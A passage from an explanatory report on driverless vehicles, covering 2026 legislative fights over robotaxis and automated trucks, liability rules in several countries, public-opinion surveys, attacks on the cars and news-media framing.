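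On October 15, the Minneapolis City Council failed to override the mayor's veto of an ordinance on driverless vehicles. The vote was seven to five, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*, and an override needed nine votes from the 13-member council. Robin Wonsley, who supported the ordinance, promised to try again. Waymo was still testing with people at the wheel and had no paying passengers in the city. That week, the council in neighbouring St Paul chose a slower approach and asked its planning commission to study safety, data-sharing and protections for workers.

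A New Jersey bill that would require self-driving cars to have several kinds of sensor was still under consideration when Axios described it in July. The state's two-year legislative session runs until January 2028. Uber has proposed a minimum share of human drivers there, which adds a commercial dispute to the one over safety.

### The bills before Congress

Dingell and Latta proposed a new SELF DRIVE Act in 2026. It would bar states and cities from regulating a vehicle whose manufacturer had a safety case on file with NHTSA. They might still be able to apply rules for vehicles already in use, according to a legal analysis that Smart Cities Dive describes. How far a city could regulate these vehicles on its own streets would depend on how courts interpreted that exception.

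The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 on February 10. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) shows that the vote took place in a subcommittee, though several news reports attributed it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft, though she expected the parties to agree eventually. Opponents objected mainly to preemption and weak data-reporting requirements.

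A bill on driverless trucks has had an easier time. On May 22 the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with the first federal framework for automated trucks and buses. Despite its title, Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, describes this committee vote and not a vote of the whole House. The bill would:

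- give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers must show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver
- require a person on board when the vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children
- require remote staff to work in the United States, and count their time monitoring a truck towards the legal limit on driving hours
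- confirm that federal preemption of state rules on truck safety also covers automated trucks

The bill would give unions a seat on the committee that advises on further rules. It offers workers more than the SELF DRIVE Act does, which probably helps explain the lopsided vote. But most of its $580 billion is for roads, bridges and public transport, so many members may have voted for it without caring much about the section on automated trucks.

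Sam Graves, the bill's chief sponsor, put off a vote in the full House until after the August recess, according to *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026). In July, a Senate committee chair was already planning to extend the existing transport law from September 30 to December 11, according to *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap* (Ogozalek, 2026). After the November election, the House committee's likely Democratic leader wanted to use the same bill as the starting point in 2027, according to *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026). Campaigners who consider the bill dangerous petitioned for a different one, but the party's incoming transport leader had discouraged the idea, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026).

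Every bill that Congress has not passed by early January will expire, so supporters of both frameworks will probably have to start again.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boston ordinance | Require a person in every automated vehicle | Apparently not adopted |
| New York State pilot | Allow driverless service outside New York City | Governor withdrew it in February |
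| New York City test permit | Let Waymo test eight cars with safety drivers | Expired in March |
| Washington, DC, bill | Allow up to 800 robotaxis | Committee rejected it in November |
| Minneapolis ordinance | Require a person in every robotaxi | Vetoed; override failed in October |
| New Jersey bill | Require cameras and two other kinds of sensor | Pending in July |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Preempt state and city rules on automated vehicles | Passed a House subcommittee only |
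| BUILD America 250 Act | Set federal rules for driverless trucks | Passed a House committee only |

NHTSA could change the division of power without a new law. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The Trump administration is also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Under the 1966 law, a final federal standard on stopping for school buses, for example, would displace any different state standard for the same aspect of a car's performance. NHTSA could therefore override some state rules even if opponents of preemption keep winning in Congress.

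### The case for one national rule

Carmakers and business groups argue that a company cannot design a different car for every state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) warns of a "patchwork" and asks Congress to define what each level of government may do. Latta says the country needs national safety standards instead of a growing number of state restrictions, according to Fox News.

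Long-distance trucking is the best example for supporters of federal rules. A truck going from Dallas to Los Angeles crosses four states. If Governor Newsom had signed either of the bills he vetoed, a driverless truck would have had to pick up a driver at the California border, which would have removed much of the saving that justified buying it. California's legislators would have shaped freight services in Texas, even though Texans can't vote for them.

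The argument that cars need national rules because they cross state lines is weaker for robotaxis, most of which never leave one metropolitan area. But it still applies around Washington, where a short trip can start in Virginia, cross the District and end in Maryland. Bills failed in all three places in 2026. National regulators also have engineers who can examine a safety case, and few city councils do.

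Preemption would help public safety only if the federal government had good rules of its own. The senators who blocked the 2018 bill feared that it would cancel state rules and put nothing in their place. Brooks made a similar complaint about the 2026 draft, calling its claim of federal authority "broad and unnecessary". A safety case that the manufacturer certifies for itself is a weak substitute for a state permit. Congress could meet much of this objection by delaying preemption until a federal performance standard takes effect.

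### The case for local consent

City officials argue that they should have a say because their residents and emergency crews deal with the cars' mistakes. Their best example is San Francisco in 2023. Before the CPUC voted, the fire department told the state that the cars had blocked its crews, but the commission treated the problem as manageable. The DMV cut Cruise's fleet within days of the vote.

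The example has limits. The city had complained about obstruction, but a crash ended Cruise's service, and the state DMV was the agency that acted. A city veto would also have kept out Waymo, whose cars have since had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

Cities have the strongest claim to decide matters that depend on local knowledge, such as where cars may stop, how they clear a fire scene and what they pay to use the street. They have a much weaker claim to regulate sensors and braking, which work the same way in Newark and Phoenix. A human-operator requirement is hardest to classify, because a city can present it as a safety rule or a labour rule when its effect is to forbid the service. If Congress wants to keep a role for cities, it will have to say whether they may impose such a requirement.

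### Who is liable when no one is driving

No American law sets a general rule for who pays when a driverless car hurts someone. State courts apply ordinary injury law, so a victim can argue that the company was careless or its product was defective. Victims of a robotaxi crash can decide whom to sue fairly easily, because one company usually runs both the car and its software. Before companies can get a permit in California, they must show they can pay $5 million in damages. Proving the case can be harder, since the company holds the software logs and the victim may need engineers to interpret them.

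Blame will be harder to assign for privately owned cars because the owner may share it. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it to punish the company. Autopilot is driver assistance, so the jury could blame a person who should have been watching the road, but in a driverless car there may be no such person.

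Traffic offences raise the same problem. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo in September 2025 for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket, because there was no driver to name on it. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of the violation, and the company must report it to the DMV. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, so police can cite the owner.

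The rejected Washington bill would have made the company operating a robotaxi fleet the legal driver of its cars and stopped it from forcing customers into arbitration. It would also have presumed that the software was in control if it had been active at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, so a company could not have avoided responsibility by pointing out that its system switched off just before impact.

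In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the lawyers who profit from crash claims the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Their trade association did lobby the Senate over arbitration in 2017 and 2018, but unions were far more prominent in the state and city disputes of 2026.

Britain has tried to settle these questions before self-driving cars arrive in large numbers. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds to the insurance rules of 2018.

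| | American practice | Britain's 2018 and 2024 Acts |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the way the car drives | Varies by state | A company that the government has authorised |
| How a victim gets paid | By claiming against the company, and proving fault or a defect if it disputes the claim | By the car's insurer, without having to prove a defect |
| Whether a person in the driver's seat can be prosecuted | Varies by state | Not for the way the car drives while it is driving itself |
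| What happens if a company misleads regulators about safety | Fines, or prosecution under general laws | A specific crime, for which managers can go to prison |

When no one in the car is responsible for it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. In other self-driving cars, the person in the driver's seat keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts.

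The 2024 Act also offers an answer to the American dispute over local consent. National officials decide whether a car is safe enough to drive itself, but a robotaxi service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, such as Transport for London. A city can therefore refuse the service without writing its own vehicle standards. The government does not expect the full system to be in force until the second half of 2027, so neither the consent rule nor the liability rules have been seriously tested.

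### China and the European Union

Chinese cities issue their own permits for particular districts and fleet sizes. They usually move a company in stages from safety drivers to empty cars and then to paid rides. Shenzhen passed the first detailed local law in 2022. It makes the owner or manager of a driverless car pay for a crash that is the car's fault, and lets them recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused it. Companies can expand quickly where a city government wants them, but the central government keeps the final say, as it showed when it halted new permits after the Wuhan breakdown.

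The European Union's check before sale, known as type approval, has covered fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first with a limit of 1,500 a year for each type. Approval applies to the vehicle and does not give a company the right to run a robotaxi service throughout the EU, because member states still control traffic law and decide where the vehicle may operate. In Germany, for example, a company also needs official approval for its operating area.

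### Does the split follow party lines?

Understanding AI predicted in 2025 that driverless cars could become common in Republican states and illegal in many Democratic ones. Some evidence supports this. Texas, Florida and Georgia have welcomed Waymo, while Boston, New York and Washington have kept it out. In 2026, the Teamsters helped defeat bills in six states. Democrats controlled the legislature in four of them, Republicans controlled Missouri's, and Minnesota's was closely divided.

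The biggest exception to the partisan split is California, which has a Democratic governor and legislature and still supplies most of Waymo's rides. Legislators from both parties voted to require a person in driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed the requirement. In Minneapolis, where the council has no Republicans, a Democratic mayor vetoed the human-operator requirement. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said in 2025 that only humans should drive cars and trucks. The House committee's 62 votes for the truck framework also came from both parties.

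States differ partly because they took up the issue at different times. Texas took the decision away from its cities in 2017, when hardly any driverless cars existed and few drivers felt threatened. Legislators in Maryland and Virginia considered their bills after Waymo had shown it could take a large share of a city's ride-hail market. Some Republican states might have found the same laws harder to pass in 2026.

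Party affiliation is a fair guide to where robotaxis were welcome early, but a poor guide to how a particular official will act now. Most of the close contests over robotaxis have been between Democrats, with Newsom, Polis and Frey on one side and union allies such as Mamdani and Lewis George on the other.

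## What the public thinks, and how it has changed

Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and more oppose than support robotaxis in their own town. Surveys since 2014 suggest that people grew warier before robotaxis were widely available. Support then rose somewhat between September 2025 and May 2026. Pollsters have often changed their questions, so some of the most quoted trends are unreliable.

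### AAA's surveys since 2016

The best-known surveys come from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club that regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid | Would trust the car | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| Late 2017 | 63% | | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | | |
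| 2022 | 55% | | |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% | About 25% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | About 25% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

AAA's surveys are poor evidence that fear of self-driving cars has fallen since 2017, when 78% of drivers said they were afraid (Fortune, 2017). That share has dropped a good deal, but so has the share who trust the cars. Only 4% of drivers were unsure in 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), compared with 26% in 2025, according to KQAK's *AAA*, probably because AAA had made that answer easier to choose. Among drivers who gave a definite answer, 80% were afraid in 2017 and 82% in 2025. Fear does seem to have fallen since 2024, as the same calculation gives 88% for both 2023 and 2024.

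Some of the swings follow well-known crashes. Fear rose by ten points between late 2017 and spring 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). During that period, Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance in a survey of about 1,000 people.

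The next big rise is harder to explain this way, because it came months before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Fear rose from 55% to 68% in the year to early 2023, according to CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. After the Cruise crash, AAA's figure fell slightly. CarList connected the rise with Tesla, whose Autopilot system was under federal investigation after several deaths. In the same year, AAA found that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive a car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Crashes involving these systems may therefore have caused some of the fear of driverless cars, even though the systems needed a driver's supervision.

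Drivers have been much keener on driver-assistance features than on self-driving cars. In AAA's January 2025 survey, 64% wanted automatic emergency braking in their next car, and 53% said they would not hail a robotaxi, according to FI Showroom. Puma, writing for one of AAA's local clubs, reported in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that only 13% thought carmakers should make self-driving a priority, down from 18% in 2022.

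### Pew's surveys since 2014

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has polled the public on self-driving cars for longer than AAA, but it changed its main question in 2026. In 2014, 48% of Americans were willing to ride in a driverless car and half were unwilling, according to The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey*. The unwilling share rose to nearly six in ten in 2017, according to PYMNTS's *Pew Says Consumers Not Ready For Robots Or Self-Driving Cars*, and to more than 62% in November 2021.

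Part of the first rise in unwillingness may come from a change of method. Pew interviewed 1,001 people by telephone in 2014 and later used a large online panel, and people sometimes give more positive answers to an interviewer than on a screen. The change between 2017 and 2021 is more reliable but small. Willingness never rose between 2014 and 2021, although companies were spending billions of dollars on the technology and promising it would soon be on sale.

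In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. 71% said "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all" (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Another 16% would be somewhat comfortable and 7% extremely or very comfortable. Someone can be willing to try a ride and still expect to be nervous, so the 71% should not be treated as a rise from 62%.

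People also used to be more hopeful about safety. In Pew's 2017 survey, 39% expected driverless cars to reduce the number of people killed or injured in traffic, and 30% expected roads to become less safe. When YouGov asked a similar question in May 2026, 21% expected fewer casualties and 34% expected more. YouGov let people say they were unsure, which lowers both figures but does not explain why pessimists now outnumber optimists. The public became less optimistic even as evidence that driverless cars were safe grew from almost none in 2017, when hardly anyone could ride in one, to a great deal in 2026.

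People have also come to expect a longer wait for self-driving cars. In 2019, 55% of the people AAA surveyed thought most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029, according to Insurance Journal (2019). In YouGov's 2026 survey, only 30% thought driverless cars were already widespread or would be by 2049.

### September 2025 to May 2026

YouGov's two surveys of American adult citizens provide the best evidence of recent change, because the company repeated many questions word for word.

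| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support driverless taxis in their own town | 24% | 31% |
| Oppose them | 58% | 51% |
| Expect widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries | 42% | 34% |
| Expect them to reduce deaths and injuries | 16% | 21% |
| Expect a positive effect on road safety | 19% | 28% |
| Expect a negative effect on the job market | 43% | 43% |
| Think a driverless car is safer to ride in than one driven by an average person | 7% | 7% |
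| Have ridden in one | 3% | 4% |

YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.7 points for the first survey and 3.9 for the second, which makes the margin for the difference between them about five points. The seven-point rise in support and the nine-point rise in the share expecting a positive effect on road safety are therefore probably real. The fall in the number expecting more deaths and injuries also exceeds that margin, but YouGov slightly reworded that question in 2026. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, also suggested in October that Americans might be warming to the cars.

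New riders can account for at most about one point of the rise in support, because the share of people who had been in a driverless car rose by only one point. Seeing the cars may have mattered more. The share who said driverless taxis operated in their town rose from 12% to 19% as Waymo expanded, though YouGov did not test whether these were the people who changed their minds.

Both surveys were done before California decided in November 2026 to bar Waymo from freeways. If the pattern of 2018 repeats, the next surveys could show that some of the new support has gone.

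### Why so few people think the cars are safer

The 7% in the table is hard to reconcile with Waymo's record of 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. In May 2026, 65% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a self-driving car. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo has carried the public since 2024. Only 9% considered driverless services safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey.

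Some of the gap comes from the wording of the question. YouGov asked about "a driverless car", not a Waymo, and other companies have published too little for anyone to know how safe their cars are. A respondent who had Tesla in mind had good reason to be unsure, but only 15% said they were, and most people chose the human driver.

A rough test based on YouGov's questions suggests that people's overconfidence in their own driving accounts for only a small part of their distrust of driverless cars. In May, 72% thought they drove more safely than a driverless car, and 65% thought an average driver did. Overconfidence is still a popular explanation. Fortune (2018) attributed much of the distrust to it, citing an AAA finding that 73% of American drivers, and 8 in 10 men, considered themselves better than average.

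Others point to the loss of control. In 2017, people who did not want to ride in a self-driving car told Pew that they lacked trust, feared losing control or had general worries about safety. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports that three-quarters of American adults want to be able to take over manually if something goes wrong. But taxi passengers have no control either. Pedestrians cannot control any of the cars around them, yet 61% of Americans thought a car driven by an average person was safer to meet at a crosswalk, while 11% chose the driverless car.

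The USC researchers also suggested that people might distrust the way other drivers would react to Waymo's cars rather than the technology itself, but the researchers could not tell which. Worrying about other drivers would be fairly sensible, since they seem to be at fault in most of Waymo's crashes, but the company's crash figures already include those collisions.

Lack of information probably explains more than any of these. In May 2026, 40% of Americans did not know whether driverless taxis operated in their state. Only 38% thought the cars had become safer over the past five years, and 22% thought they had become less safe. Few people read crash studies, and they don't notice the crashes that robotaxis avoid. Yet Americans expect the technology to improve. Asked which would be safer in 50 years, 30% chose a driverless car, nearly as many as the 34% who chose an average driver.

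### Does riding change people's minds?

Companies hope that people will lose their fear after a first ride, and at first sight the surveys support them. Bishop reports that 40% of people who have been in a driverless car feel very or extremely comfortable about riding in one, compared with 5% of people who have never tried it. Batur and Pendyala found a similar gap in a nationwide survey of 8,567 adults, which a University of Texas research centre ran in February and March 2026. Nearly 72% of riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, but only 21% of everyone else would.

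However, people who were already comfortable with self-driving cars are more likely to try a ride. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had been in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or a two-year degree. The figures were 12.8% for people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% for those aged 65 or over. Younger and better-educated people also tend to start out more comfortable with the idea.

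Self-selection could in principle produce the whole gap in comfort between riders and other adults. In Pew's figures, 5% of adults have ridden in a self-driving car and 40% of those riders are very comfortable, so very comfortable riders make up about 2% of all adults. In total, 7% of adults are very comfortable. If riding never changed anyone's mind, nearly 30% of the very comfortable group would have taken rides, compared with about 3% of everyone else. That difference is big but not absurd, given that graduates are already six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education.

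It is also uncertain how many people have ridden in a driverless car. Pew found that 5% of Americans had, and Batur and Pendyala found 7%. In Los Angeles County, one of Waymo's largest markets, 5% had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year. It would be surprising if the whole country had as much experience as Los Angeles, even though the national figures include rides from any year and some people will have tried a Waymo on holiday. Some respondents may be counting trips in Teslas that a person was supervising.

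Surveys of one city over time offer better evidence. GrowSF, a local political group, found that support for robotaxis among San Francisco voters rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. Waymo opened to everyone in the city between those dates, so experience with its cars may well have won people over. But Cruise, whose cars had caused many of the complaints about blocked fire crews, also left the city in that period. The poll can't separate the effects of these two changes.

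Three-quarters of Americans think communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and people who had ridden in self-driving cars were just as likely to think so as people who had not. Riders were, however, about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport and to support public spending on it. A city's residents could therefore come to like robotaxis and still want the power to regulate them.

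To settle the question, researchers would need to offer free rides to randomly chosen people, including reluctant ones, and compare their later opinions with those of people who received no offer.

### Age, sex and party

Older people and women are consistently more wary of self-driving cars. In AAA's first survey, 81% of women and 67% of men were afraid to ride in one, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Ten years later YouGov found a similar gap.

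| May 2026 | Enthusiastic about driverless cars | Very worried about them |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 38% | 24% |
| Women | 25% | 41% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 47% | 26% |
| Aged 65 and over | 16% | 47% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% |
| Independents | 29% | 32% |
| Republicans | 35% | 35% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 26% | 38% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 44% | 19% |

Both patterns are awkward for supporters, who often present older people and women as the passengers with most to gain. In the Pew Research Center's 2021 survey, 72% of Americans expected driverless cars to help older and disabled people. But Pew also found that 53% of people over 50 called the cars a bad idea for society, compared with 37% of younger adults. The over-50s may see the benefit but not want it for themselves, or they may think it applies to people older than they are.

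In the USC survey, 21% of women in Los Angeles County rated driverless services as safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft. This supports the claim that some women prefer a car with no driver, though both percentages are low.

Party makes very little difference. In September 2025, 25% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were enthusiastic, while in May Democrats were slightly less enthusiastic than Republicans. Republicans' enthusiasm rose by 14 points between the two surveys, but each included only about 320 Republicans, so the size of that change is uncertain. The lack of a clear divide fits the state and city disputes, in which Democrats have often opposed each other.

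### Jobs and regulation

Job losses among drivers worry Americans about as much as breakdowns do. When YouGov asked in May about the disadvantages of a driverless taxi, 59% chose job losses and 59% chose technical malfunctions. Since September, the share choosing malfunctions had fallen by six points and the share choosing job losses by only one.

In a much-reported study from the University of California San Diego, a far higher share of respondents, about 85%, expected ride-hail and delivery drivers to lose their jobs if driverless cars came into widespread use. More than 46% expected a wider income gap, and about 6% a narrower one, according to UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*. In The Star's *Robotaxis could see 'public backlash' amid job loss fears, study says* (2026), Behram Wali, who led the study, warned of a possible "public backlash".

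Wali's 2026 study used answers that 4,631 people gave Pew in November 2021, so it is not evidence that robotaxis' recent growth has alarmed people. In 2017, 81% of Pew's respondents already expected people who drive for a living to lose jobs. People who expect job losses do not necessarily oppose the cars for that reason.

Wali's most useful finding is that people who knew more about the technology, or had more education and income, were more willing to ride in driverless cars and also more likely to expect them to increase inequality. If that is right, teaching people about the cars may attract passengers without easing their economic concerns, and unions could keep some sympathy even among Waymo's customers.

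Americans agree much more broadly on regulation. In May, 71% wanted driverless cars to be more regulated, including 49% who wanted much more regulation, while 6% wanted less. Even in Texas, which took away its cities' power over the cars in 2017, people who support self-driving cars in principle want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies, according to Ardary (2026), in *Poll*. "More regulated" can mean anything from better crash reports to a ban, so both sides can claim this majority.

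In a 2021 survey, people's views on whether driverless cars would be good for society were related to whether they would want to ride in one. Forty-four percent thought widespread use of driverless cars would be a bad idea for society, 26% thought it would be a good idea, and 29% were not sure (Pew Research Center, 2022). Of those who thought it would be a bad idea, 89% would not want to ride in one.

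### Britain, China and Germany

Britons are even more doubtful than Americans. In January 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 British adults whether the country should allow fully driverless cars on its roads. At the time, hardly any of them had seen one on a British road.

| | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, January 2026 | Should fully driverless cars be allowed on British roads? | 20% | 62% |
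| United States, May 2026 | Would you support driverless taxis in your city or town? | 31% | 51% |
| London, June 2026 | Do you support the use of robotaxis in London in principle? | 29% | 42% |

Londoners appear less hostile than the rest of the country, perhaps because the city's population is younger and many residents don't own a car. But the GLA survey offered "neither support nor oppose" as an answer and the national one did not, so some of the difference in opposition comes from the answer options. Support in London was higher among men, people aged 35 to 49 and residents of inner London, where the first services are likely to operate.

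When YouGov asked 1,000 Britons in October 2025 which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were the same, 85% preferred one with a human driver and 6% a driverless one. Among British drivers over 65, 46% would "definitely not" ride in a self-driving car, compared with 16% of those aged 25 to 34, according to TransportXtra.

Opinion in Britain does not seem to have moved much. In November 2026, 73% of Britons were uneasy about riding in a driverless car, the highest share in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. An earlier YouGov poll, taken when crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot were in the news, also found 73%, though the two surveys may have been worded differently. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that Londoners were mostly uncomfortable too, but tended to expect the cars to become as safe as human-driven ones.

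Sources disagree about what worries Britons most. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, says it is job losses. In the GLA's June survey, only 25% of Londoners put jobs among their three main concerns, well behind collisions (41%) and technical failures (39%). People limited to three concerns may leave out one they would readily acknowledge if asked about it alone.

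Surveys usually find the most support in China. In an older poll by the law firm Kennedys, 63% of Chinese respondents supported fully autonomous vehicles, compared with 45% in Singapore and 28% in Britain. Kennedys suggested that people are more open to the technology where car ownership has a shorter history. But LondonLovesBusiness reported that in the same poll, only 15% of respondents in Hong Kong, where most households have no car, were comfortable with driverless taxis, compared with 55% in mainland China and 23% in Britain. Trust in the government or pride in national industry might explain the Chinese figure better. Online surveys in China also tend to reach richer city residents.

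A survey by the consulting firm Deloitte produced a different ranking. In India 63% of respondents were concerned about fully autonomous vehicles, compared with 52% in both Britain and the United States, 43% in China and 36% in Germany. Germans were less concerned than the Chinese, though one country is a poor guide to the whole European Union. National differences are hard to explain with confidence when a change of question can reorder them.

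### Attacks, traffic cones and burned cars

A small number of opponents have attacked the cars. The first well-documented attacks took place in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing vans with safety drivers. The Arizona Republic reported in December 2018 that police had recorded at least 21 incidents in about two years. People threw rocks, slashed a tyre and tried to force vans off the road. One man pointed a revolver at a safety driver, then told police that he hated the cars and mentioned the woman Uber's car had killed in nearby Tempe. Waymo often chose not to press charges.

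The San Francisco protests of summer 2023 were organised and mostly harmless. Members of Safe Street Rebel, a group that campaigns for public transport, walking and cycling, found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop a driverless car until someone took it off. They posted instructions online before the state's vote on letting Cruise and Waymo charge fares throughout the city. They objected that robotaxis put more cars on the street and carried cameras that police could use, so a better crash record would not have satisfied them. Waymo called the protest vandalism. The stopped cars could also block traffic, one of the protesters' own complaints about robotaxis.

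In February 2024 a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo, smashed its windows and set it on fire with a firework. Nobody in the crowd issued a demand, and people in San Francisco have burned ordinary vehicles and a city bus during celebrations, but many commentators treated the fire as a revolt against technology. In June 2025 protesters against immigration raids burned at least five Waymos in downtown Los Angeles, and the company suspended service in the area. Some apparently feared the cars' cameras, while others may have chosen the cars simply because they were expensive and had nobody inside who could be hurt or drive them away.

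Some neighbours have complained about ordinary nuisances such as noise. In Santa Monica in 2025, people living near a Waymo depot blocked its cars because the beeping of reversing vehicles kept them awake.

These incidents are a poor measure of public opinion. If GrowSF's figures are right, support in San Francisco rose by more than 20 points during the period that included the Chinatown fire. Waymo's paid rides nationwide doubled in the 14 months after April 2025, despite the fires in Los Angeles. A small minority of willing passengers is enough to fill a robotaxi company's cars, and far fewer people are enough for a protest. The larger group of people who dislike self-driving cars but neither ride nor protest have mostly influenced events through the officials they elect.

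## How the news media have framed the subject

Most people have never been in a driverless car, so they know about them mainly from the news. Studies have usually found that European coverage is neutral in tone and mainly about companies, with brief periods of alarm after crashes. Researchers know much less about recent American coverage.

A frame is the angle from which a news story presents a subject. A reporter can write about a Waymo launch as a business success, a threat to taxi drivers or a test of a city's power over its streets without getting any facts wrong. Kwak (2020) points out in *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* that the same facts can leave readers with conflicting ideas.

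### What a content analysis can show

Researchers measure frames through content analysis. They collect the articles that match a set of search terms, write rules for labelling them and count the labels. The labels might record whether an article mentions a risk, whom it blames and whether its tone is positive. Labelling by hand limits most studies to a few hundred articles, so Kwak trained software to do it.

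Two people usually label some of the same articles to test the rules. They will agree on some labels by luck, so researchers often report a score called Cohen's kappa, which allows for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by luck)

In the first trial for a German study of coverage in 2017 and 2018, the readers agreed on 82% of labels. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.64 out of a possible 1. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced 50% agreement. The researchers dropped a rule that asked whether an article presented the obstacles to self-driving cars as surmountable, which had a kappa of only 0.26. People often disagree about what an article implies, even when they can agree fairly easily on whether it mentions a crash.

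Counting labels does not show whether coverage is accurate. King (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Fatal Automated Vehicle Crashes*, examined local news about 202 fatal Tesla crashes and found the word "fire" in 30% of cases. In a related database of 71 cases, 26% involved a fire, compared with 3.3% of crashes in conventional cars, so reporters may have been describing what happened rather than sensationalizing it. Content analysis also cannot show whether readers noticed a frame or believed it.

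### Promises and missed dates

For most of the 2010s, journalists usually reported that self-driving cars were about to arrive. Many of these predictions came from executives at the companies building the cars.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would experience the cars within five years | Waymo began carrying selected Phoenix residents in 2017, with safety drivers, and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020 |
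| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft said most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's service began in 2025 and had about 1,300 vehicles in December 2026 |
| October 2024 | Musk said Tesla would start producing the Cybercab before 2027 | Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas by December 2026 |

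Brin's prediction was nearly right, if a small trial with safety drivers counts. Musk's forecast included cars that customers already owned, which he expected a software update to turn into robotaxis. Six years after his deadline, Tesla had about one robotaxi for every 750 he had forecast. His predicted date for the Cybercab was much more accurate.

News organisations often repeated forecasts about self-driving cars as facts. The Guardian told readers in 2015 that they would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, and Business Insider said in a 2016 headline that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. According to *Who cares about AVs* (Lesteven and Thébert, 2022), French headlines also tended to announce that a vehicle would arrive in a particular year, and rarely said that it might. In August 2013 the technology site Numerama reported that Google and Uber were launching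 self-driving taxis. Its source was a speculative piece about the future, and the site published a correction after readers complained.

Lesteven and Thébert also traced how one tentative forecast came to be repeated as a certainty. In December 2017 the financial newspaper Les Echos reported a consultancy's estimate that robotaxis could cut new car sales by 32% by 2030. Two tweets from the newspaper's staff and accounts got 8 and 10 retweets. Five days after the article appeared, a popular commentator tweeted that robotaxis *will* cut sales by 32%, and 130 accounts shared it.

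Reporters who had earlier treated the companies' plans as proof of success later made the opposite mistake, treating slow progress as proof of failure. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". The headline matched the pessimism at the time, as Argo AI closed that month, but less than four years later Waymo was giving half a million paid rides a week.

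### Whom should the car kill?

From about 2016, journalists wrote many stories about whom a self-driving car should kill if it could not avoid a crash. The question is a version of the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

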